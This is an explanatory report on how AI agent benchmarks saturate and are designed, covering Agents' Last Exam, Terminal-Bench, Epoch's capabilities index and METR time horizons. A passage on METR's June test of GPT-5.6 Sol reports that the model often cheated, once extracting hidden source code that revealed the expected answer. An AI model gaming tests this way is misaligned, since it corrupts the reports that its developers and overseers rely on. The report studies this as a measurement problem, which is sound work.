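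The highest and lowest of these scores are almost ten points apart. On version 2.0 the record rose by 17 points in roughly five months, so ten points corresponds to about three months of progress, which is a large uncertainty for a benchmark that saturates in seven months.

Developers choose other settings as well. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its comparison table listed the model at 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. Fable's highest setting cost $44.70 per task and produced a lower score than its second-highest. The choice of setting may be innocent, but it means that a "best score" is often the highest from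 several configurations, and developers have the most reason to search for a good configuration when launching a model.

### Is saturation getting faster?

The five benchmarks in the table that have reached 85% took 24, 20, 12, 7 and 6 months to do so, in order of release. Most of this apparent speed-up could come from the way the list is put together, because it leaves out benchmarks that haven't saturated yet. A benchmark released in March 2026 would be on the list in December only if it had saturated within nine months. The newest saturated benchmarks would therefore show the shortest times even if the typical speed had never changed.

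The dates on which they reached 85% are more informative, because all five fall between April and September 2026, even though the benchmarks were released over almost two years. A simple explanation is that the models of those six months were much better than earlier ones, so scores on old and new benchmarks passed 85% at about the same time. If so, a benchmark's "time to saturation" mainly reflects how long before that improvement it was released.

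The two SWE-bench successors offer somewhat better evidence of acceleration. SWE-bench Verified took up to 18 months to go from 33% to 80.9%, while SWE-bench Pro went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though its tasks were supposed to be harder. However, by the time a successor appears, developers have spent a year or more training models and building harnesses for the same kind of task, which helps scores rise faster. Broken tests on both benchmarks also make the comparison less precise.

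The cleanest measure of speed comes from running old and new models on one fixed version. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page makes this possible, because it includes models that are older than the benchmark. All of these ran in Anthropic's Claude Code:

- Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, resolved 23.6% of the tasks.
- Opus 5, released on 24 July, resolved 53.9%.
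- Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, resolved 64.8%.

That is a gain of 41 points in less than four months, on the same tasks and with the same developer's harness. The top score has risen more slowly since then. The 67.2% that Artificial Analysis measured in November is only 2.4 points above Opus 5.5's score, and part of that difference may come from a change of evaluator.

Scores on other benchmarks have jumped even more. Opus 5 had the best score, 30.0%, on the first leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research workflows. The leaderboard's nine entrants included GLM 5.3, which was released in mid-August. On 3 September, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 34.6 percentage points in about three weeks.

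Yet over the same summer, scores on some benchmarks barely changed. On the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 (released in June) at 53.5%, Opus 5 (July) at 53.4% and GPT-6 Astra (September) at 53.3%. These scores stagnated well short of saturation. The benchmark tests whether models can write code that a project's maintainers would accept, which is close to what an employer wants. The contrast with Terminal-Bench-Science is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the speed of agent progress.

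### Which benchmarks get into the record

A list of well-known benchmarks is a biased sample, because developers advertise the tests on which a new model has improved, and a test that nobody runs has no score history. A 2022 study by Ott and colleagues covered 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and found that many never came into wide use. Only about a third of the score histories they classified had risen and then levelled off. This suggests that benchmarks in general saturate less reliably than the well-known ones. Most of the benchmarks in the study did not test agents, however, so the figure does not predict how many of today's agent benchmarks will saturate.

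Stanford HAI's report compares benchmarks over a longer period and finds that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months, though the same chapter later describes harder tests as staying useful "for only a few years". The report also describes SWE-bench Verified as going from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, but these are percentages of a human baseline. As of early 2026, the best model had resolved only 80.9% of the tasks.

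Scores are also hard to compare across versions of a benchmark, because designers usually build a new version from tasks that current models fail. Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on version 3.0 of the terminal benchmark than on version 2.1, although it had not become worse at terminal work. Agents will have failed some of the selected tasks because of a fault or a tight time limit, and repairing those tasks raises scores, as happened a month later.

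Terminal-Bench may never saturate again, however capable agents become. Its maintainers now remove a task when every model class in the latest generation of every family solves it five times out of five, according to their notes on version 4.0. Two tasks met that rule in August. If the maintainers keep removing solved tasks and adding harder ones, the best score could stay around 60% for years while agents steadily improve. To measure that improvement, they would have to keep running older models on each new version, as they have done so far.

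### Expectations against results

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its designers expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI, because an AI that solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person. Six months later, in the adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified also made future progress look smaller than it was. Extending the trend from February 2026 would have predicted a score of about 83% by April, but the actual score was 93.9%.

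Extrapolating from earlier gains would have overestimated recent scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions. Its designers intended it to be the last closed-ended academic test that AI would need. Models gained 30 points on it in one year, according to Stanford HAI's report. At that pace, a model with access to tools would have gone from 64.7% in April 2026 to about 77% in September, but the best score in OpenAI's September table was 65.0%.

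## How do designers decide how hard a benchmark is?

Designers set much of a benchmark's difficulty before any agent attempts it. They choose where the tasks come from, how long those tasks take a person, whether to keep the ones that current models can already solve, how much of the result must be right, what tools, time and money an agent gets, and whether the tasks stay secret. These choices can greatly change an agent's score. On Agents' Last Exam, which launched in June 2026, the same agent, OpenAI's Codex harness running GPT-5.5, scored from 0% to 64.7%, depending on the group of tasks and the scoring rule.

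### Turning a finished project into a task

SWE-bench's designers could collect thousands of tasks from GitHub, but that only works where professionals publish their work along with tests. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues asked professionals to submit projects they had already completed, usually over days or weeks. Each task has to be a whole workflow. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of another race is acceptable because it combines tracking the animal, cutting it out, compositing and colour matching. Long workflows are harder for agents partly because an early mistake can ruin every later step.

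Each task has to get through five review gates:

1. An advisory committee recruits specialists in each field.
2. A specialist submits a past project, with a description, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to score it.
3. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, much as a conference does with papers.
4. Engineers write the program that sets up the computer and scores the result, and do a trial run.
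5. A committee of experts checks that the specialist's own answer is right, that the scoring is neither impossibly narrow nor too lenient, and that the agent has enough information to succeed.

The last gate targets the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. When the paper appeared, 323 of the 1,490 task instances had not yet passed this gate. Of those that had, 150 were public and 1,017 were private. The results table covers 152 public tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The instances cover 55 fields, and some workflows supply several instances. One machining workflow, for example, has 18 different workpieces and one scoring program.

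Human working time is a popular measure of difficulty, but here it was only an entry requirement for tasks. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that leads the project, lists the tasks as taking humans anywhere from hours to weeks. Agents work at a very different pace. On the easiest 67 tasks, Codex averaged 2.3 hours per task, while a simpler harness with the same model averaged 18 minutes and passed almost as many.

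Sun and colleagues report no human pass rate, so nobody knows how a second expert would do under the agents' conditions. That expert might not get a perfect score. In one task, the agent gets nine chest X-rays on which two readers have drawn different boxes around suspected atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and it has to choose the better reader for each X-ray. The scoring program compares its choices with a hidden reference. Because the task depends on two readers having disagreed, a competent radiologist might well lose marks on it too.

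### Time, tools and money

Agents' Last Exam gives an agent five hours for each task, and 3.8% of runs reached that limit. Even if all of those runs had passed with more time, the average pass rate would have risen by less than four points, so the time limit explains little of the difficulty. On the hardest tasks, 6.4% of runs reached the limit, but they had earned almost no credit by then.

Tools may affect difficulty more. The agent can use a command line and 14 desktop actions, such as clicking, dragging and typing. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents mostly avoid it and write scripts instead. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from agents attempting, without looking at the design, work that a person would do by eye in a design program.

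The benchmark has no spending limit, and spending more can make it look easier. In the paper, Anthropic's Claude Code harness with Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks for about $1,900. The archived leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists the same combination at 27.0%, for $3,985. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, does not explain the change, but a higher effort setting would account for both the higher score and the higher cost. Newer models can achieve similar scores for much less money. GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% of the tasks for $21, a slightly higher share than the best agent at launch had passed for about $570. If designers had capped spending at a few dollars for the whole exam, it would have been close to impossible in June, but perhaps not by autumn.

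### How much of the work has to be right

The most common scoring method in Agents' Last Exam is what Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score. The scoring program first checks one or more preconditions. If any fails, the task scores zero, however good the rest of the work is. If all hold, the program rates the work's quality from 0 to 1.

In the machining workflow, the agent has to write instructions for a computer-controlled cutting machine, and the precondition is that the tool must not collide with the part or gouge it. The program then simulates the cut, samples points on the finished surface and compares them with a reference part:

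score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

If 90% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 99% are within 2 mm, the part scores 0.63 + 0.297, or about 0.93. This score counts toward the agent's mean score but not its pass rate, which counts only full credit. A single collision would reduce the part's score to 0.

A collision can wreck an expensive machine, so that precondition makes economic sense. Other preconditions are harder to defend. In a music task, the agent has to transcribe a recording for an orchestra of 27 instruments and deliver a printable PDF, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file but apparently not the other two, so the program gave it zero without comparing any notes. A client would certainly have missed the PDF. But the agent would also have scored zero if only the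 screenshot had been missing. The screenshot is there to prove that the agent produced the sheet music in real notation software, and few clients would pay for that proof.

Even without preconditions, requiring every part to be right makes a task much harder. If a deliverable has ten independent parts and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, its mean score is 95% but its pass rate is about 60%.

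Partial credit, by contrast, can overstate the value of an agent's work. In an animation task, the same agent had to reproduce about 13.6 seconds of a singer's body movements. It delivered about four seconds, with the motion damped, and scored 43%. On the X-ray task, it looked closely at only a few of the nine cases, labeled the rest using rules of thumb and scored 33%. Neither result is worth a third as much as the finished job, and the X-ray labels may be worse than useless because someone would have to find the wrong ones.

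On the easiest tasks, the best agent's mean score at launch was about 27 points above its pass rate, and the gap has not closed. On the archived leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has a mean score of 83.9% on the same tasks and a pass rate of 53.7%. The tasks are almost saturated if the 85% rule is applied to the mean score, even though the best agent still fails nearly half of them.

Developers use different measures to report results on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives 59.3% without naming the measure, but the figure matches Astra's mean score on the leaderboard, where its pass rate is 34.2%. Google has used both measures, according to the *Agents' Last Exam* page on LLM Reference, a third-party tracker. Google quoted a pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October, and a model card gave an average rubric score of 75.8% in November. The figures from the Chinese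 developers Moonshot and MiniMax match pass rates.

The tracker ranks all of these numbers in one list. It also shows a "trend" of +32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November, which is exactly Google's mean score minus Moonshot's pass rate of 43.2%. Almost all of that increase comes from comparing two different metrics. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, which ranks every model by pass rate, the best Google model is only 2.5 points ahead of Moonshot's.

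Changing the scoring rule can also change how models rank, as it did when Mercor (2026) stopped rewarding noncommittal answers on APEX-Agents, its benchmark of professional work.

### Tiers that depend on what models can do

Sun and colleagues sorted the public tasks into three tiers, so that researchers who can't afford to run all of them can choose a subset. The table gives pass rates. The tiers add up to 160 tasks but the set has only 152, so eight tasks seem to belong to two tiers.

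| Tier | Tasks | How the designers describe it | Codex with GPT-5.5 at launch | Best agent at launch | Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Current agents can partly complete these workflows | 38.1% | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from each of the 55 fields | 22.7% | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest workflows, on which most agents pass nothing | 0% | 2.6% | 15.8% |
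| All distinct tasks | 152 | | 24.0% | 24.0% | 38.2% |

The paper's abstract gives 2.6% as the average pass rate on the hardest tier. But in the paper's results table, 2.6% (one task out of 38) is the best configuration's pass rate, and the average is below 1%.

The designers describe the tier as the workflows on which most agents score zero, so a near-zero average is built in. If a teacher made a new exam from the questions that the whole class got wrong, the class would score zero on it that same day, whether the questions were a week or ten years ahead of the syllabus. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an account of a talk by two of the researchers, is therefore wrong to take the average as a sign that agents are further from doing economically important work than leaderboards imply.

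Scores on the tier soon rose. Opus 5.5, released in September, passed six of the 38 tasks. Some of the rise may not require a better model. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed none of the 38 tasks in the paper but three on the archived leaderboard, where its bill for the tier was $2,091, up from $840. Luck also affects scores. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, it will fail about 50 on its first run. A tier made of those 50 would give it a launch score of zero, but it would pass about 25 of them on a second run.

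The mix of difficulty tiers also affects the headline pass rate. The designers put the entire hardest tier into the public set, where it makes up a quarter of the tasks, while the private pool has a larger share of easy tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed nothing in the hardest tier, so its 24.0% pass rate on the public set would have been 32% without that tier. When Sun and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the full pool, its pass rate was higher than on the public set.

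The middle tier is arguably the best guide to progress, because the designers chose it to cover every field, regardless of how models performed. The best pass rate on this tier rose from 23.6% to 32.7% by autumn, more slowly than on either of the other tiers. That increase is only five of the tier's 55 tasks, too few to measure the pace precisely.

### Throwing out the tasks that models can solve

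Many benchmark designers use adversarial filtering, which keeps only the tasks that current models fail. But none of the five gates in Agents' Last Exam rejects a task because an agent can already do it.

On Dynabench, a platform from 2021, people wrote test examples for a model and saw its answers immediately. They tried to find cases that the model got wrong but other people could get right. Researchers could then train a stronger model on these examples and start another round. The benchmark was meant never to stay saturated, because the examples would get harder as the models improved.

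Humanity's Last Exam applied a similar filter to expert academic questions. Contributors could send a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. The designers logged more than 70,000 attempted submissions, of which about 13,000 passed this filter, and the final exam has 2,500 questions. When it came out in early 2025, leading models scored below 10%. As with the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, the filter had largely determined that result in advance, because it excluded most of the submitted questions after a model answered them correctly.

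Adversarial filtering is useful because an exam that today's models already pass can't measure future models, and running hundreds of solved tasks wastes money. Its least visible drawback is that it concentrates errors. A model will usually "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so faulty questions tend to pass the filter. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answers, and that models solve 80% of the sound questions and fail all the faulty ones. The filter removes 776 sound questions and leaves 194, along with the 30 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 3% to about 13%.

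OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern, since more than half of the tasks that its model kept failing were faulty. Designers who filter this way therefore need more human checking than those who don't, and the checking should come after the filtering.

Filtering also makes the tasks less typical of real work. Suppose an accountant's month consists of 100 tasks and an agent can do 90 of them. The agent would score 0% on a benchmark built from the other ten. That score would help a developer decide what to work on next, but an employer who took it as the share of the accountant's tasks the agent can do would be off by 90 percentage points. Terminal-Bench's rule of removing tasks that every leading model solves has the same effect, but more slowly.

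Agents' Last Exam is less skewed toward hard tasks than Humanity's Last Exam, because its tasks came from paid work and its designers kept the easy ones. But its hardest tier is a filtered set, so the skew grows as people put more weight on that tier.

### Private pools and rotation

A task is easier for a model that has seen the answer, so Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of their tasks. They plan to rotate the set, about every six months according to Snorkel AI, by making some private tasks public and retiring old public ones.

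OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest how much fresh material can affect scores. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had already been exposed to these vulnerabilities in some form, so it built a version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and Sol scored 5.5%. Memory may explain part of the fall, but the new vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit, and the scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

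So far, keeping tasks private does little to protect the Agents' Last Exam scores that people quote. Snorkel AI describes the official leaderboard as scored on held-out private tasks, but both published leaderboards cover public tasks, which anyone can study and train on.

Rotation also makes scores hard to compare across versions, as with Terminal-Bench. The current version of the benchmark, v1.1, has 122 tasks, down from 152, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain why. (The old version's archived page advertises 147 tasks, but its percentages only fit 152.) GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 34.2% to 42.6%, but both figures work out at 52 tasks passed. Kimi K3, in Moonshot's own harness, passed 43 tasks on each version. Opus 5.5 passed 58 on the old version and 53 on the new one.

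At least five tasks appear in the samples for both versions. If v1.1 is mostly the old set with 30 tasks removed, Astra and Kimi K3 had failed nearly all of those 30. The designers may have had a good reason to remove them, such as faulty scoring or expensive software licences. Still, a model that passed as many tasks as before gained more than eight points.

### The record from June to late 2026

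This table shows the best pass rate on all public tasks over time. The figures for July onwards come from Snorkel AI's two leaderboards, and Opus 5.5 appears twice because it has a result on both sets.

| Date | Agent | Task set | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June (launch) | GPT-5.5 in Codex | v1, 152 tasks | 24.0% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | v1 | 30.6% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | v1 | 32.2% |
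| Early September | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | v1 | 34.2% |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | v1 | 38.2% |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | v1.1, 122 tasks | 43.4% |
| By November | Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | v1.1 | 45.9% |
| By early December | GPT-6.2 Astra | v1.1 | 47.5% |

Between the first and last rows of the table, the score rises 23.5 points in about six months. Of that gain, 5.2 points come from the switch to the smaller set, since the same model, Opus 5.5, was scored on both sets. Another 2.6 points may come from a change in how the launch leader was measured, because the archived leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 26.6% rather than 24.0%. The remaining gain of almost 16 points can be attributed to newer models and their harnesses.

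This is slower than progress on the benchmarks that saturated earlier in the year. GPT-5.5 in Codex, for example, had already reached 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when it got 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen 4 now lead Agents' Last Exam with 47.5%, 46.9% and 46.7%, a spread of one task in 122. If their scores stay there, the benchmark will have stagnated well before it saturates.

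### Would saturation mean that agents are ready for the job?

Sun and colleagues chose the word "Last" partly to mark a threshold. They argue that an agent that passes the exam for a profession has shown it is ready for sustained, economically valuable work in that profession. Their argument is reasonable because the tasks are complete projects that somebody once needed, the agent has to decide for itself how to complete them, and it is scored on the result.

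Most of the failures also look real. Sun and colleagues used language models to help sort the failed runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 by cause. In 30% the agent chose a wrong strategy, in 25% it lacked specialist knowledge, and in 17% it gave up early or left out deliverables. Only 10% failed because of the wrong format, file location or structure, which a colleague could often fix in minutes. An agent that made none of these mistakes would be much more useful to an employer.

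But it is hard to certify a whole profession with so few tasks. Of the 122 tasks in v1.1, 19 are in business and finance, two are in law and one is in the social sciences. One of the legal tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register. By the usual 95% standard, an agent that passed both legal tasks could still have a true pass rate as low as 22% on legal tasks of this kind, because an agent with that rate would pass both about 5% of the time. Passing all 19 tasks in business and finance would put the lower limit for that field at 85%. The private pool is large enough to give tighter limits in many fields, if someone runs the agents on it and publishes the results by field.

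Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of task that passes the gates. Each task comes with its input files, a full description and a checkable deliverable, which excludes the work of finding out what the client wants. The missing human baseline is also a problem. If experts under the same conditions would pass 70% of the tasks, agents at 70% would already match them, and the last 30 points would reflect the scoring more than the agents' readiness.

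Sun and colleagues point out that progress speeds up once a field has a widely used benchmark, because developers work towards it. Developers then have a reason to train on tasks like the public ones, and the public score could rise faster than ability at the work. Testing agents on the private pool is a way to detect this. For Opus 4.7, pass rates on the public set and the full pool had a correlation of 0.89 across groups of fields, and the full pool was somewhat easier. If a later agent did clearly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, its public score would no longer be good evidence that it could do work outside the benchmark.

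## How can progress be measured when single benchmarks run out?

Terminal-Bench went through five versions in 15 months, and scores on one version can't be compared directly with scores on the next. To track progress for longer than a benchmark lasts, researchers need a scale that many benchmarks can share. Two are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. The time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people.

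### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The statistics behind the index come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score climbs as capability grows. A benchmark is saturated when capability is so far above its difficulty that the curve is almost flat.

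Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), equal *α*(*C* − *D*). Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 95% on Easy, and a new model scores 5% on Hard. The log-odds are +2.94 and −2.94, so the old model is 2.94 units above Easy and the new one is 2.94 units below Hard.

The two scores don't show which model is better. They are consistent with Hard being 2 units harder than Easy, which would make the new model 3.9 units weaker than the old one, and equally consistent with Hard being 8 units harder, which would make the new model 2.1 units stronger.

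To choose between them, someone has to run one of the models on both benchmarks. Say the old model scores 1% on Hard, which is −4.60 in log-odds. Then Hard is 7.5 units harder than Easy, and the new model is about 1.7 units more capable than the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 99% on Easy.

This link is weak, though, because it depends on a score near zero. If Hard has 100 tasks, the old model solved one. If it had solved two, the gap between the models would have been 0.9 instead of 1.7. A benchmark of medium difficulty makes a much better link. If the old model scores 30% on one and the new model 70%, the gap is again 1.7, but if either model solved one more task out of 100, the gap would change by only 0.05.

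Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. They didn't include release dates or computing power in the calculation, so the steady rise in estimated capability was not assumed in advance.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would probably expect the benchmarks to saturate later than they do.

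### What a point on the index is worth

Adding 10 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale is therefore a matter of convention, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on that scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for the same speed-up in four measures, including METR's time horizon, and found it in the index and some of the others.

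Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, projected 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, but still just inside the interval. Astra had also scored above the trend line. Two high scores in a row are weak evidence that progress has sped up, though Bogaart and colleagues rightly call Fable's "just one data point".

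The index doesn't measure economic value. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5's score at 230 instead of 150, the index would be rising by 70 points a year, but the models and their economic effects would be the same. Equal gains on the index can also differ in value. A 14-point gain that raises an agent's success rate on a firm's tasks from 5% to 15% may save the firm nothing, while a 14-point gain that raises it from 90% to 97% might let the firm stop checking the results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

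A single number per model also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability score predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Many of the benchmark scores used to build the index come from outside sources that ran different models in different harnesses, and any errors in those scores also affect the index.

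### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale does have a unit that people understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do each task while a clock runs. They get the same instructions as the agent and have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would.
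2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*), where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length. Each doubling of the length lowers the log-odds by *b*.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 77% of its runs on half-hour tasks and 23% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. The log-odds of success are +1.2 and −1.2. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling. They reach zero after two doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at two hours. A success rate of 80% means log-odds of 1.39, which the agent reaches 2.3 doublings below two hours, so its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

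Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

### From seven months to "unreliable"

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the doubling times. Where METR gives ranges, they are 95% confidence intervals.

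| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, a new set of tasks alone made progress look about 20% faster. Estimates for individual models changed more, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version falling by 57%.

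The estimates for strong models are also very uncertain. On the expanded suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

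GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, shows how little those few tasks can settle. The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

- With cheating counted as failure, METR's usual rule, the horizon was 11.3 hours (5 to 40).
- With the cheating runs discarded, it was 71 hours (13 to 11,400).
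- With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.

The upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI's index is consistent with that judgment, with Sol at 161 and Claude Fable 5 at 162. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's public plot had already ended with Mythos in May.

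### Can METR simply add longer tasks?

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR can and should build a bigger benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the current suite's 82 shortest tasks, those under four minutes, tells us almost nothing more about its abilities. Tasks are most informative near the length at which a model fails half the time, and the suite has few such tasks for strong models.

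METR agrees that it needs longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. Increasing the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 has already helped. With the expanded suite, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimated times for the rest. METR typically gets about four human attempts per task, so timing 50 new tasks of 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours of professional work, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Models may also improve faster than new tasks can be built and timed. METR staff answered the post by pointing to MirrorCode, a coding benchmark that models had partly saturated before its builders finished it.

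*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from how well models do on the tasks, instead of running a human study. That would be far cheaper, but it only works if difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, though outside that range it rose about as METR's formula assumes. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated how difficulty depends on task length from the data instead of assuming a straight line.

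Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by early 2025, so the record since 2023 includes most of this easier range, which may explain some of the faster doubling in those years. A doubling in 2024 may have taken less improvement than a doubling does now, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

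### Whose hours, and at what kind of work?

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied METR's time-horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer software, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't show how long a task agents can complete in accounting or animation. The time a task takes a human may also not be the right measure of difficulty in every field, since agents' success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer.

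The people METR times are also new to the code, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Suppose an employee who knows the project could do the same job in 30 minutes. Handing it to an agent would then save at most 30 minutes, less the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. (METR's trials with developers working on familiar code measure the saving directly.)

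The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score them. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Half the time is not enough

An employer can rarely use an agent that fails half the time. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

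The gap is wider than a simple model would predict. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a model in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Under that model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, which would put the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 at 93 minutes.

One possible reason for the difference is that METR fits a single curve to tasks of every length, so a few silly failures on tasks of under a minute flatten the curve and pull the 80% point down. A commenter on the Opus 4.5 post suspected that fixing such failures would lengthen the 80% horizon considerably. If so, the 27-minute figure is partly a result of failures on very short tasks and may not show how well Opus 4.5 does on half-hour ones.

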